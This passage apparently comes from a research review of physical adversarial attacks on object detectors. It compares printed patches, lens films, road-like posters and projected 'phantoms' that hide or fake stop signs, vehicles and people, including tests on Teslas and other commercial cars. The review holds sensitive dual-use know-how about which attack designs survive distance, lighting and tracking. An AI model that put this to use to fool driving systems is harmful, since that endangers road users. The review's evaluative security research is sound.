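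A patch can affect objects it does not touch. Lee and Kolter computed a patch that raised YOLOv3's overall loss in many simulated views. It covered about 4% to 8% of the image and worked at any position. At a threshold of 0.5, it cut mAP on COCO from 40.9 to 7.2. Some of that drop may come from false boxes, because the patch drew most of the detector's candidate boxes towards itself.

They also printed the patch on ordinary paper and held it in front of a webcam. The patch made the detector miss objects elsewhere in the picture, including moving ones. The effect was weaker on objects farther from the patch, and some confident detections remained. No success rates were given, so the demonstration shows that a printed patch can work but not how often.

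An attacker with access to the camera can put a transparent film on the lens instead of changing the scene. Nobody could align single pixels on a lens, so Zolfi and colleagues used eight blurry, coloured ovals and optimised their positions, sizes, shapes and colours. They aimed to hide stop signs from YOLOv5 without disturbing other detections. They tested the printed film by pointing a webcam at a computer screen playing driving videos.

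With the film on the lens, the detector missed 42% of the stop signs it had previously found, compared with 21% for a film with random ovals. About half of the misses could therefore have come from putting any coloured shapes in front of the camera. The detector missed similar shares of other objects with the two films, 22% and 19% respectively. Plain red and cyan films hid more than 90% of stop signs but also more than 80% of everything else, which an operator would probably notice.

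Zolfi and colleagues also tried plain films on the front camera of a Tesla Model X. With a cyan film, the car's display showed a red traffic light as green. This required only a coloured film and access to the lens, with no computed pattern.

Newer detectors remain vulnerable to patches. Yuan and Zhang hid objects from YOLOv8 and RT-DETR in rendered scenes, although the effect weakened as the camera moved away from the view they had used to compute the patch.

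A patch that succeeds in a digital test may still fail when printed. *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (2022) describes patches designed to fill their own area with false detections and to hide objects nearby. The researchers fixed a four-foot-square printed patch to the roof of a Jeep and filmed it from a drone. They found no frame, at any height, in which the attack worked as intended, though they had expected it to fail only above a certain altitude.

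## How often do physical objects create false detections in real scenes?

In *APRICOT*, Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2019) printed patches designed to make a detector report an object that is not there, whereas most early printed patterns were meant to hide something. The team, from MITRE, a non-profit organisation that runs research centres for the US government, asked volunteers to photograph the patches in public places. These photographs are still the best evidence on how such patches perform outside a laboratory.

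### Sixty patches in a thousand photographs

The patches targeted Faster R-CNN, SSD and RetinaNet, three detectors trained on COCO. Braunegg and colleagues computed 60 patches, one round and one square for each of ten classes per detector. The classes included apple, cat, clock, person and suitcase. They used expectation over transformation (EOT) with random backgrounds, positions, sizes and rotations, then printed each patch 10 inches (25 cm) across on matte card.

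Twenty volunteers received three patches each in the summer of 2019 and photographed them with their phones in at least five places, varying the distance, angle and lighting as they liked. This produced 1,011 photographs, each with one patch. The patch typically fills about 2% of the picture.

A patch succeeded if the detector reported at least one box with a confidence above 0.30 and an IoU with the patch of at least 0.10. This overlap limit is loose, but the patches often triggered several small boxes inside their own area, and a stricter limit of 0.50 lowered the success rate only slightly. Braunegg and colleagues ignored boxes more than twice as large as the patch, so that a bench behind it would not count as a false detection.

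For comparison, they also pasted each patch digitally into 15 COCO images. The table shows how often each detector responded to the patches computed for it.

| Detector | Chosen class, digital (%) | Chosen class, photographed (%) | Any class, digital (%) | Any class, photographed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 50 | 17 | 89 | 43 |
| RetinaNet | 39 | 3 | 78 | 29 |
| SSD | 23 | 6 | 70 | 20 |

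The photographed patches were much smaller than the digital ones, so printing and photography may not account for the whole drop in detections. The digital patches filled 5% to 25% of the image, while 94% of the photographed ones filled less than 10%. Faster R-CNN reported the chosen class in 50% of the digital images and 17% of the photographs, but among patches that filled less than 10% of the image, the rates were 7% and 15%. Size can therefore explain the whole drop on that detector. It can't explain the drop in detections counted regardless of class, which fell from 80% to 41% even among the small patches.

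The few photographs with a large patch also suggest that larger patches work better. Where the patch filled at least a tenth of the picture, Faster R-CNN reported the chosen class in all 11 photographs, SSD in about half of 34 and RetinaNet in 6 of 19. Most volunteers stood too far away for the patch to fill that much of the picture. The simulated patches used in the optimisation had filled at least 5% of the image, so the patch in a typical photograph was smaller than any of them.

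The false boxes had a similar distribution of confidence scores to the detectors' other boxes, so raising the threshold would have removed many correct detections too.

Braunegg and colleagues also ran a different Faster R-CNN model, which they had not used to compute any patch, on the 873 photographs in their test set. Of the 4,428 boxes scoring above 0.30, 273 were on a patch, or 0.31 per photograph. One piece of card therefore produced about three times the 0.1 false positives per image that would be reasonable for a working pedestrian detector.

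### What would a blank card have done?

A blank card might also have triggered some of these detections. Braunegg and colleagues did not photograph blank or randomly patterned cards, so the 43% has no direct baseline.

The labels give some reason to suspect that the detectors were classifying the patches as ordinary coloured objects. In the digital images, they often labelled square patches as kites and round ones as doughnuts. In the photographs, they labelled round patches as kites and umbrellas, and sometimes as frisbees or sports balls, and square ones as televisions, handbags, books and kites. None of these was a target class, but they are reasonable labels for a brightly coloured disc or square, since COCO has no class for a printed card. Lau and colleagues found the same kind of error in ordinary photographs, where a detector labelled a coin as a clock.

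Detectors responded almost as often to patches computed for other detectors as to their own. Faster R-CNN detected an object on 43% of its own patches, 39% of SSD's and 33% of RetinaNet's. RetinaNet did so on 29% of its own and 34% of Faster R-CNN's. If the computed pattern caused most of these detections, each detector should have responded most to its own patches. RetinaNet's results suggest otherwise, but they don't prove it, because patterns can transfer between models.

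*DisPatch* (2025) comes closest to supplying the missing control, though by accident. It tests defences on the 873 APRICOT test photographs, using other trained versions of the same three detectors. One defence, PAD, looks for patches and paints them black. The detectors still reported many of the black shapes as objects.

| Photographs | Chosen class reported (%) | Any class reported (%) |
|---|---|---|
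| Patch left as it was | 8.2 | 42.4 |
| After PAD | 1.7 | 33.8 |

If the black shapes are a fair substitute for plain cards, the computed pattern accounts for only about 9 of the 42 percentage points. The substitute is imperfect, because PAD may have missed some patches or covered only part of them, and pure black pixels look different from a real card. *DisPatch* also does not mention discarding large boxes, so both percentages in the last column may include some real objects behind the patches.

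The chosen-class results are much better evidence that the computed pattern matters. Painting over the patches removed about four-fifths of those detections, and there is no obvious reason why a plain card would look like a cat or a suitcase. The best estimates of the attack's own effect, for a small card in an ordinary scene, are therefore the chosen-class rates of 17% for Faster R-CNN, 6% for SSD and 3% for RetinaNet.

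Even these figures may include detections that occurred because a patch looked like its target. Some of the patches do, such as one for "apple" that contains apple-like shapes. Braunegg and colleagues suggest that a computed pattern can trigger a stronger response in a network than a natural object does. To test that, they would have needed to photograph a printed picture of an apple as well.

Controls are more common in studies of other attacks. In *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025), a detector found a person with a confidence above 0.9 when they held blank paper, but missed the same person with the computed patch. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) compares its patches with a black screen and random noise, and criticizes many physical tests for presenting only isolated successes. *SABER* (2025) tests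 a textured object that disturbs the detection of a nearby vehicle. Its control is a plain grey cylinder in the same position.

A test of a creation attack needs to compare the computed pattern with an ordinary picture of the target, as well as with an empty scene and a plain or random card. If the ordinary picture causes false detections just as often, the attacker did not need to compute a pattern.

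### Posters that become vehicles

Wang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Triggers, Visible Threats!*, made all three comparisons, but only in digital images. Their attack, AdvRoad, produces posters that look like road surface and make a car's detector report a vehicle. They tested it on three 3D detectors, BEVDet, BEVDet4D and BEVFormer, which use camera images to estimate each object's position around the car in metres. BEVDet4D also uses earlier frames. Each detector came in two versions, one that processes images with a convolutional network (ResNet50) and one that uses a transformer (Swin).

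They rendered 2-by-4-metre posters onto the road at two positions in each of 1,000 images from nuScenes, a collection of driving scenes. All the posters lay 7 to 10 metres from the car, almost directly ahead or behind. An attempt succeeded if the detector placed an object within 2 metres of the poster's centre. The last column shows AdvPoster, an earlier attack from the same group, which optimises a poster's pixels directly without trying to make the poster look like a road.

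| Detector | Empty road (%) | Random poster (%) | Photograph of a vehicle (%) | AdvRoad (%) | AdvPoster (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVDet, ResNet50 | 1.5 | 8.0 | 30.4 | 62.6 | 91.0 |
| BEVDet, Swin | 1.2 | 1.7 | 25.7 | 60.2 | 91.8 |
| BEVDet4D, ResNet50 | 1.2 | 3.4 | 45.1 | 49.1 | 86.9 |
| BEVDet4D, Swin | 1.2 | 1.4 | 23.4 | 39.1 | 92.7 |
| BEVFormer, ResNet50 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 6.3 | 44.5 | 82.6 |
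| BEVFormer, Swin | 1.5 | 1.5 | 20.9 | 37.3 | 83.9 |

On five of the six detectors, a random poster raised the error rate by at most about two percentage points, so the mere presence of a poster explains very little here. This result differs from the one for the black shapes in APRICOT, probably because detectors can mistake a random rectangle for a book or a television more easily than for a vehicle on the road.

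An ordinary photograph of a vehicle accounts for much more of the effect. On BEVDet4D with ResNet50, it caused false detections nearly as often as AdvRoad, but on BEVFormer with ResNet50, AdvRoad was seven times as effective. Across the six detectors, AdvRoad's computed, road-like pattern beat the photograph by 4 to 38 percentage points. AdvPoster beat the photograph by a wide margin on all six, so a computed pattern can be far more effective than a photograph if it doesn't have to look like asphalt.

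All these results use a confidence threshold of 0.1, which Wang, He and colleagues took from earlier studies. That is much lower than the 0.30 used for APRICOT. There are no results for higher thresholds, so it is unclear how many of the false vehicles would remain. AdvRoad's success on BEVDet with ResNet50 fell from 62.6% to 23.3% when the false object had to be within half a metre of the poster's centre.

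The 62.6% also depends on choosing a new poster for each driving image, which an attacker cannot do with a printed poster because it stays the same as the car approaches. AdvRoad first trains an image generator on more than 2,000 drone photographs of road surfaces, rewarding posters that resemble a road and fool the detector. Then, for each driving image, it searches in 30 steps for the poster that works best in that scene. Without this search, a randomly chosen poster from the generator succeeded in only 23.4% of attempts on BEVDet with ResNet50, less often than the photograph of a vehicle. An attacker could improve on this by testing many posters and printing the best.

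AdvPoster is more realistic in this respect because it uses the same pattern in every scene, but people would easily notice it on a road. It is also easier for a manufacturer to learn about and counter. After the detectors were trained further on images that included the known posters, AdvPoster caused false detections less than 2% of the time and AdvRoad about 20% of the time.

### The road posters in print

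To test a printed poster, Wang, He and colleagues built their own platform with a front camera and a laser scanner. They trained a 3D detector for that camera and the test area, using the scanner only to label object positions. They then printed a selected AdvRoad poster on cheap banner fabric and laid it on the ground.

| Condition | Successes | Attempts | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In sunlight | 170 | 344 | 49.4 |
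| Partly covered | 92 | 210 | 43.8 |
| Wrinkled | 103 | 256 | 40.2 |
| In shade | 78 | 276 | 28.3 |
| Indoors | 57 | 292 | 19.5 |

Colour and lighting affected the result more than damage did. The AdvRoad pattern differs subtly from the road's colour, so a poor print or dim light can remove much of it. Wrinkles and partial covering usually just moved the false box, which suggests that the whole poster contributes to the effect. Wang, He and colleagues did not test the poster in rain or at night, where they expect it to work poorly.

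These rates are high for a printed object, but the researchers report no control tests with plain fabric or a printed photograph of a vehicle on this platform. The digital comparison makes it unlikely that plain fabric would reach 49%, but a photograph might. The detector was also trained for a single camera and a particular setting, so the figures may not apply to a detector in a production car.

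### Stop signs where there are none

Two earlier studies created false stop signs. Eykholt and colleagues, whose posters and stickers for hiding stop signs appear in the previous section, also computed a sticker meant to make YOLOv2 detect a stop sign where there is none. The optimisation first raises a box's objectness above 0.2, then raises its score for "stop sign". Because the box's confidence is the product of the two, the second score has to reach only 0.5 for the box to pass their confidence threshold of 0.1.

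Eykholt and colleagues put several copies of the sticker on a cupboard and an office wall and filmed them from within 10 feet (3 metres). YOLOv2 reported stop signs in 25% to 79% of the frames, depending on the video. With several stickers in view, each one may have worked much less often. If there were four stickers and each worked independently, those rates would correspond to about 7% and 32% per sticker. The researchers call the results preliminary. They had spent less time on this attack than on hiding signs, and found it more sensitive to the sticker's size, its surroundings and the movement of the camera.

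Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Seeing isn't Believing*, had much more success outdoors. They generated a 60-centimetre poster to make YOLOv3 report a stop sign. A poster that works from far away may fail close up, because the detector handles large and small objects on different grids. They therefore nested one pattern inside another. From a distance, the whole poster appears small enough to trigger the fine grid, which they considered the easiest to fool. Close up, the inner pattern alone is the right size to trigger that grid.

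The researchers mounted the poster on a stick beside a road and filmed it with a phone from a passing car, starting 25 metres away. The table shows the share of frames in which the attack succeeded.

| Speed | Straight road (%) | Turning left at a crossroads (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 6 km/h | 63 | 81 |
| 30 km/h | 76 | 78 |

A car at 30 km/h covers 25 metres in three seconds, so at 30 frames a second, a 76% success rate means a false stop sign in about 68 of 90 frames. This is the strongest result for a printed creation attack on a moving camera, but it comes from a 2018 detector and a few drives on one sunny day. The tests also did not compare the computed poster with a plain poster or an ordinary picture of a stop sign. The picture would probably have worked very well, since it is almost the same thing as a real sign. The computed poster is therefore useful to an attacker mainly if people do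 not recognise it as a sign.

### From frames to a car's reaction

Driving software combines detections over time, so the share of frames in which an attack succeeds does not directly predict how a car would behave. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) found in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* that commercial sign-recognition systems commonly keep a detected sign in memory until the car has passed the sign's location, even if the camera stops detecting it.

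This makes creating a sign easier than hiding one. Suppose the system has n chances to detect a sign, and an attack succeeds independently with probability p each time. A false sign enters the memory if the attack succeeds at least once, which has probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A real sign stays hidden only if the attack succeeds every time, which has probability pⁿ. With p = 0.25 and n = 5, the false sign enters the memory 76% of the time, while the real one stays hidden 0.1% of the time.

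Other systems may treat brief detections differently. Wang, He and colleagues expect driving software to dismiss as sensor noise an object that appears in only one or two frames. An attack with the same 25% success rate could therefore make one car register a false stop sign but have no effect on another.

The advantage for creation attacks on commercial cars is mostly theoretical. Wang, Xie and colleagues road-tested only hiding attacks, on four vehicle models. Only 2 of the 30 combinations of attack, sign and vehicle worked, whereas the original studies reported an average success rate of 51.6% on other detectors. That gap is a reason not to assume Zhao's poster would work on a commercial system.

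### Projected people and advertisements

The clearest demonstrations on commercial systems used pictures of ordinary objects rather than computed patterns. In *Phantom of the ADAS*, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2020) showed such pictures to two driver-assistance systems, a Tesla Model X and a Mobileye 630. They call each picture a phantom, meaning an object without depth, projected or shown on a screen, that the system treats as real.

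In one test, Nassi and colleagues projected a person onto a closed road and drove a Tesla towards it with cruise control set to 18 mph. The car braked to 14 mph. In another, a stop sign appeared for half a second in the corner of an advertisement on a television beside another car, and the Tesla stopped in the middle of the road. They later got the same reaction with a sign shown for only 125 milliseconds. The Mobileye system issued false notifications in response to projected signs and signs in advertisements.

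To measure how long a phantom has to be visible, they also projected stop signs onto a white screen 2 metres in front of the Tesla for between one frame (about 41 milliseconds) and one second. The car detected every sign that lasted longer than 416 milliseconds. A human driver could easily miss a sign that brief, particularly inside a moving advertisement.

Seven separate traffic-sign detectors had similarly high error rates, accepting between 81.2% and 99.7% of the phantom signs that the team had filmed at night on nine surfaces. These percentages may be somewhat too high, because the researchers had used a sign detector to pick out the phantoms. Projection is also limited by daylight, which washes out the picture.

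The Tesla had radar and ultrasonic sensors, neither of which should have detected a solid person on the road. Nassi and colleagues suspect that the software used a "better safe than sorry" policy, acting on the camera's detection even when the other sensors did not confirm it. They could not check this because they had no access to the software. The tests used Tesla hardware from 2020 or earlier, so they do not show how a current car would react.

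### A computed pattern or a decoy?

A projected image of a pedestrian can cause a false positive because the detector correctly recognises the shape of a person but does not detect that the figure is flat. A computed patch that looks like coloured noise can also cause one, but in that case the detector reports a class of object that people often cannot see in the picture.

A picture is simpler for an attacker because it requires no knowledge of the detector and should work on many models, since they have all learned what a person or a vehicle looks like. But people recognise it too, so a large photograph of a car on a road would attract attention, whereas a poster that looks like the road might not. The attacker can avoid this by showing the picture very briefly or placing it where nobody is watching.

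Manufacturers also need different remedies for adversarial patterns and for objects that look like cars. Training on known patterns almost eliminated the effect of AdvPoster, but a detector can't learn to ignore everything that looks like a car. It needs other evidence that the object is real, such as depth, movement or a plausible position in the scene. A person looking at the same flat image from one fixed camera would sometimes need that evidence too.

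## How do distance, viewing angle and the camera change the result?

A printed pattern stays the same as the camera moves, but its image does not. It shrinks with distance, narrows when the camera is off to one side, and changes colour with the light. A single success rate averages over all these conditions. Yuan and Zhang therefore report an operational envelope, the range of viewing conditions in which a fixed patch works:

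E = {θ ∈ Θ : S(θ) = 1}

Here θ is one combination of distance, angle and camera settings, and Θ is the set of combinations studied. S(θ) is 1 if the attack succeeds with that combination and 0 if it fails. In practice, Yuan and Zhang group pictures by distance and angle and report the success rate for each group.

### One patch, many positions

Yuan and Zhang's printed patches on seven real objects succeeded in 45.3% of photographs overall, but the success rate varied enormously with the camera's position. They took about 305 photographs of each object, estimated the camera's position for each one, and rendered their 3D model of the patched object from the same place. They also tried the common shortcut of warping the flat patch to fit the view and pasting it into a picture of the scene.

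| Distance (m) | Angle (degrees) | Success in photographs (%) | Success in 3D renderings (%) | Success with pasted patch (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 | Under 15 | 62.6 | 58.6 | 50.0 |
| Under 1 | 15–45 | 30.2 | 31.7 | 57.7 |
| Under 1 | Over 45 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 59.9 |
| 1–3 | Under 15 | 60.7 | 63.7 | 44.5 |
| 1–3 | 15–45 | 49.0 | 53.4 | 47.2 |
| 1–3 | Over 45 | 66.9 | 61.6 | 55.6 |
| Over 3 | Under 15 | 24.7 | 42.2 | 13.9 |
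| Over 3 | 15–45 | 20.2 | 34.8 | 8.3 |

The target was an image classifier, so the percentages do not measure how often a detector would miss an object or make a false detection.

At close range and viewing angles beyond 45 degrees, the printed patch almost never worked, but tests with the pasted version gave a success rate of 60%. Pasting keeps the patch clear at angles where a real one is badly foreshortened or partly out of view. Beyond 3 metres, the pasted tests underestimated how well the printed patch worked.

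The highest success rate, 66.9%, came from photographs taken at angles over 45 degrees from 1 to 3 metres away, so the results do not support a simple rule that steep angles defeat a patch. Each group combines several objects with different patches, so the mix of easy and hard targets may differ between groups.

Results from the 3D renderings were within about five percentage points of those from the photographs up to 3 metres, but 15 to 17 points too high beyond that. Yuan and Zhang suspect that errors in the reconstruction matter more when the object covers few pixels, and they rely on the renderings only for shorter distances.

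Yuan and Zhang then used rendered scenes, including 28 driving scenes with traffic signs, to test patches that hide objects from two detectors, YOLOv8 and RT-DETR. Detectors also miss unpatched signs from awkward positions, so they subtracted the miss rate without the patch from the miss rate with it.

This difference shrank faster with changes in view in the driving scenes than in scenes centred on one object. The range of views in which the patch worked was also lopsided. A car passes a roadside sign on one side, so moving the camera one way may turn the sign further from view while moving it the other way does not. The two detectors were sensitive to different changes in view, so a test on one is a poor guide to where a patch will work on the other.

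Larger patches generally succeeded more often but still failed at some distances and at steep angles. None of these tests covers creation attacks. The closest evidence comes from the APRICOT photographs, in which detectors responded more often to patches that filled more of the picture.

### How many pixels are left at a distance?

For an object facing the camera, the width of its image is

width in pixels = f × W / Z

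where f is the focal length in pixels, W is the object's real width and Z is its distance. Take a camera with a focal length of 2,000 pixels, which gives a picture 1,920 pixels wide a field of view of about 51 degrees. A pattern 1.19 metres wide, the long side of an A0 poster, covers 2,000 × 1.19 / 60 ≈ 40 pixels at 60 metres and 4 pixels at 600 metres. Viewed from 60 degrees to the side, it covers only half as many, because cos 60° = 0.5.

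A camera needs at least two pixels to record a light stripe next to a dark one. The narrowest pair of stripes it can record on this pattern is about 6 centimetres wide at 60 metres and about 60 centimetres wide at 600 metres. Only two of the wider pairs fit across the whole pattern, so an attack at 600 metres has to rely on a few blocks of colour instead of fine texture.

A square pattern that covers 1,600 pixels, or 4,800 colour values, at 60 metres covers only 16 pixels, or 48 values, at 600 metres. In the earlier linear example, each value had a weight of 0.001, so a pattern that moves every value by half its full range could change a score by 2.4 at 60 metres but only 0.024 at 600 metres. Raising a background box's confidence from 0.20 to 0.30 took a score increase of 0.54. Real detectors can give much more weight to individual pixels when they look for small objects, so these numbers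 illustrate the trend and do not set a limit.

Many detectors also shrink the picture before processing it. Reducing it from 1,920 to 640 pixels across leaves the pattern 13 pixels wide at 60 metres and little more than one pixel wide at 600.

At 600 metres, a vehicle 7 metres long would still cover 23 pixels of the original picture, so the detector might find the vehicle even though the poster on it was too blurred to make out. An attacker who wants the detector to report a false vehicle at that range would probably do better with a full-size decoy, because its outline would still be visible.

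With a longer lens, one with a focal length of 20,000 pixels, the poster again covers 40 pixels at 600 metres. Test results that give only the distance are therefore hard to apply to another camera. The number of pixels across the pattern is more useful, but it does not account for the air between the camera and the object, which lowers contrast.

### Patterns designed for long distances

Attackers can allow for some of these losses. Cheng, Hu and colleagues, in *Full-Distance Evasion of Pedestrian Detectors in the Physical World* (2024), designed a printed sheet, 72 by 50 centimetres, to hide the person holding it from YOLOv5. Earlier methods had simulated distance just by shrinking the pattern. Cheng and colleagues added haze, the blur of the camera and the filters that phones apply to make pictures look better. Their formula for haze is

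I(d) = I₀ · e^(−βd) + A · (1 − e^(−βd))

where I₀ is the object's colour up close, A is the colour of the sky near the horizon, d is the distance and β depends on the air. As d grows, every colour fades towards A. If haze halves the contrast over 300 metres, only a quarter remains at 600 metres, however long the lens is.

The researchers fitted their simulation to photographs of printed images at seven distances. They found that only the coarse part of a pattern survives at long range, but the coarse shapes that work far away can be wrong close up. So they optimised the coarse part mainly for long distances, then adjusted the fine detail for short ones.

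Across distances from 3.5 to 41 metres, the finished pattern hid people in 74% of photographs on average. The rate was 65% with the better simulation alone and 22% with neither improvement. Training an older pattern on much stronger random changes in colour and noise reduced its success rate from 22% to 8%. Training on random simulated changes, known as expectation over transformation (EOT), seems to help only when those changes resemble real ones.

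A further test included two controls, a random pattern and no sheet at all. The table gives the share of people the detector missed.

| Distance (m) | Computed pattern (%) | Random pattern (%) | No sheet (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 39 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | 41 | 0 | 0 |
| 15 | 98 | 0 | 0 |
| 21 | 93 | 0 | 0 |
| 28 | 97 | 15 | 0 |
| 38 | 73 | 1 | 2 |
| 45 | 65 | 20 | 29 |
| 50 | 100 | 100 | 98 |

The 100% at 50 metres is meaningless, because the detector missed almost everyone at that distance anyway. Without that row, the average is 72% for the computed pattern and 5% for the random one. The computed pattern worked better at 15 to 28 metres than at 5 metres, so getting closer does not always help the attacker.

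With the example camera, the sheet would be about 32 pixels long at 45 metres. The phone used in the test had different optics, so this is only a rough guide. The results show that a pattern can work with a few dozen pixels, still far more than the four that remain of the poster at 600 metres.

A version printed on clothing also produced some unintended boxes, as YOLOv5 drew "person" boxes around small, vaguely human shapes in the pattern. The pattern hid people in 76% of cases when a correct box had to overlap the person with an IoU of at least 0.5, but in only 38% when any overlapping box counted. An operator might therefore still have been alerted to many of the people counted as hidden under the stricter rule.

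### What the camera does to the pattern

Software called an image signal processor turns the raw output of a camera's sensor into a finished picture by filling in missing colours, removing noise and adjusting the white balance and contrast. Each manufacturer does this differently.

Wei, Wang and colleagues (*Revisiting Adversarial Patches for Designing Camera-Agnostic Attacks against Person Detection*, 2024) compared two cameras and four phones by photographing people with printed patches. An older patch hid the person from YOLOv5 in 35% of the pictures from a Canon camera, 10% to 20% of those from four other devices, and none from an iPhone. A patch of random noise never hid the person. There were only 20 pictures per device, so 35% is seven pictures, and the smaller differences between devices could be chance.

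Wei and colleagues then optimised a new patch against a simulated image processor, alternating between improving the patch and changing the processor's settings to weaken it. The new patch hid people in 90% to 100% of the pictures on every device, compared with 55% to 85% for a patch made the same way without the simulated processor. An unfamiliar camera therefore gives little protection against an attacker who has prepared for many kinds of processing.

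JPEG compression did not reliably protect the detector either. It lowered the new patch's success rate only from 95.8% to 93.3%. For two simpler versions, it raised the rate from about 70% to 90%, perhaps because compression also made the people harder to detect.

In digital tests, a rival patch called T-SEA lowered average precision more than the new patch did (to 21.2%, compared with 37.7%), but it hid fewer people (44.5%, compared with 54.4%). Much of T-SEA's effect on average precision came from large numbers of false boxes.

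An attacker can also exploit the differences between cameras. *Adversarial Imaging Pipelines* (2021) describes attacks designed for one camera's processor or lens that don't affect other cameras, even when they all feed the same classifier. More than 90% of these attacks produced the wrong label the attacker chose. A defender who tests with a different camera could miss such an attack.

Digital tests can miss some effects of lighting. In *Breaking the Illusion* (2024), Schack, Petrovic and Saukh placed a patch of the kind that Lee and Kolter had designed to suppress detections elsewhere in the picture in a small indoor scene. They kept the camera's exposure time fixed. When the light was so bright that parts of the picture turned pure white, the patch stopped working. Brightening the picture digitally did not have this effect, and dimming the real light made little difference.

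Under a coloured lamp, YOLOv3 scored a mean average precision (mAP) of 0.40 with the printed patch in view. It scored 0.14 when the colour was simulated digitally, so the digital test made the attack look much stronger than it was. These results come from one scene with a few objects, and automatic exposure might have prevented some of the overexposure.

Movement also blurs the pattern. If the example camera turns at 10 degrees a second, the scene moves across the picture at about 350 pixels a second. With an exposure of one hundredth of a second, every point smears over about 3.5 pixels. This would blur the fine detail of a pattern 40 pixels wide and nearly erase the detail in one 4 pixels wide. Yuan and Zhang did not include motion blur in their main measurements, but they say future tests should add it.

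### From single frames to a whole encounter

An attack can have a high average success rate and still fail every time from certain positions. Lou, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *R-PGA*, argue that this is a common weakness of camouflage for hiding vehicles, because the usual methods optimise only for average performance. Their method searches for the angles, distances and lighting in which the camouflage works worst, then improves it for those conditions. In physical tests, they report that the detector's average precision was 6.12% lower than with the best competing method.

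The effect of the weak positions depends on how the system combines its frames. Suppose a camera records 20 frames as it passes an object, and an attack succeeds in 25% of frames on average. Neighbouring frames are nearly the same picture, so successes tend to come in runs. The simplest calculation, which treats the frames as independent, leaves this out. To include it, suppose that a success is followed by another success 92.5% of the time and a failure by a success 2.5% of the time, which keeps the average at 25%.

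| Aim of the attack | Success per encounter, independent frames (%) | Success per encounter, frames in runs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| False object in at least one frame | 99.7 | 54 |
| False object in three frames in a row | 20 | 45 |
| Real object hidden in all 20 frames | Less than 0.001 | 6 |

For the top row, the chance that the attack fails in all 20 frames is 0.75²⁰ = 0.3% if the frames are independent, but 0.75 × 0.975¹⁹ = 46% if successes and failures come in runs. Assuming independence therefore greatly overstates the attack's chance of success against a system that reacts to a single detection. It understates that chance against a system that waits for three detections in a row, because runs make three successes in a row more likely.

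Tracking software can make hiding harder still. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (2019) considers a tracker that keeps following an object for 60 frames, or two seconds, after the detector loses it. The paper estimates that a hiding attack would need to succeed in more than 98.3% of frames. If frames were independent, even a 98.3% success rate would be too low for a reliable attack, because the chance of 60 successes in a row would be only about 36%.

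However, a tracker also gives the attacker another target. The same paper describes a method that misleads the tracker's prediction of where an object is going. The method needed to fool the detector in only two or three consecutive frames on average, and reached 100% success in 20 video clips with as few as three frames.

Errors may also disappear in planning and control, which come after tracking. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites earlier work in which attacks that made more than 70% of detections fail could still have no effect on the complete driving system.

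### Tests on commercial cars

Tests on production cars date back to at least 2019, when *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* reported that altered speed-limit signs consistently fooled one car's recognition system in real driving. The four-car study by Wang, Xie and colleagues suggests that such results do not carry over easily to other models.

Only two combinations in that study succeeded. Both involved stop signs and the same car, and each attack worked in all three runs. In the original papers, the two methods had transferred to other detectors 18.9% and 46.1% of the time. A method with a modest average transfer rate in the laboratory can therefore work every time on one product and fail on all the others.

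To test the cars' memory, Wang and colleagues showed each parked car a sign for one to three seconds and took it away. They waited for up to a minute, then drove past the place where the sign had been. Three of the four cars still responded as if it were there. This memory cannot fully explain the failed attacks, because all six attacks on the car without it failed, and the car that was fooled twice had it. The researchers also drove at only 5 mph (8 km/h), which gave the cars more time to detect each sign than they would have on a normal road.

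Since they could not road-test every attack, Wang and colleagues also estimated success per encounter from measurements on ordinary detectors. They divided the approach to a sign into n stretches and measured the share of frames in which the attack succeeded in each. For a car with a memory, their estimates are

hiding = Πᵢ hᵢ^(d/(nvt))

creation = 1 − Πᵢ (1 − aᵢ)^(d/(nvt))

where hᵢ and aᵢ are the success rates of the hiding and creation attacks in stretch i. The sign is detectable over a distance d, the car travels at speed v, and t is the shortest time in which the car can memorise a sign. A faster car has fewer chances to detect the sign, so the exponent is smaller.

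The method that Eykholt and colleagues had used to hide stop signs succeeded in all frames at 25 to 30 metres but in only 10% at 5 to 10 metres. Its success rate averaged 56.8%, but its estimated success rate per encounter was 6.6%, because the car would almost certainly detect the sign at some point as it drove past.

With the method of Zhao and colleagues, attacks that hide a sign succeeded in 87.1% of frames, about three times the rate for attacks that create a false one. Per encounter, however, hiding succeeded an estimated 45.1% of the time and creation 87.6%. On six detectors that the attacks were not designed for, the per-encounter estimates were 12.4% for hiding and 64.2% for creation. The formulas assume that each chance to memorise a sign is independent of the others, so they probably overstate creation and understate hiding if successes come in runs.

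*T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) provides more direct evidence on creation. It tested an attack called DiffSign on commercial sign-recognition systems from two car brands. On a sunny afternoon, the researchers placed the attack in front of the car or beside its path and drove past ten times in each scenario, moving the car away after each run to clear its memory. In 97% of runs, the car displayed a false sign, either a 5 km/h speed limit or "Children Crossing".

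This is strong evidence that a physical object can make a commercial car display a false sign. An ordinary printed copy of a speed-limit sign might well do the same, so the 97% does not measure how much the computed design contributed. The measured effect was a symbol on a screen, and a driver who noticed a 5 km/h limit on an open road would probably ignore it.

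## What has been shown for aerial, thermal, radar and laser sensors?

Most of the physical tests described so far used ordinary colour cameras within a few dozen metres of the object. Armed forces also watch from aircraft and satellites, and they use thermal cameras, radar and laser scanners, each of which responds to a different property of an object. A printed pattern that misleads a colour camera may have no effect on a radar. Researchers testing aerial and thermal cameras have nearly always tried to hide something, while several groups have made laser-scanner systems detect objects that did not exist.

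### Aerial cameras

An aerial camera usually records the same three colours as a phone camera, but it looks down on objects that may cover only a few dozen pixels and point in any direction. A car roof or an aircraft wing gives the attacker a large surface that faces the camera almost directly.

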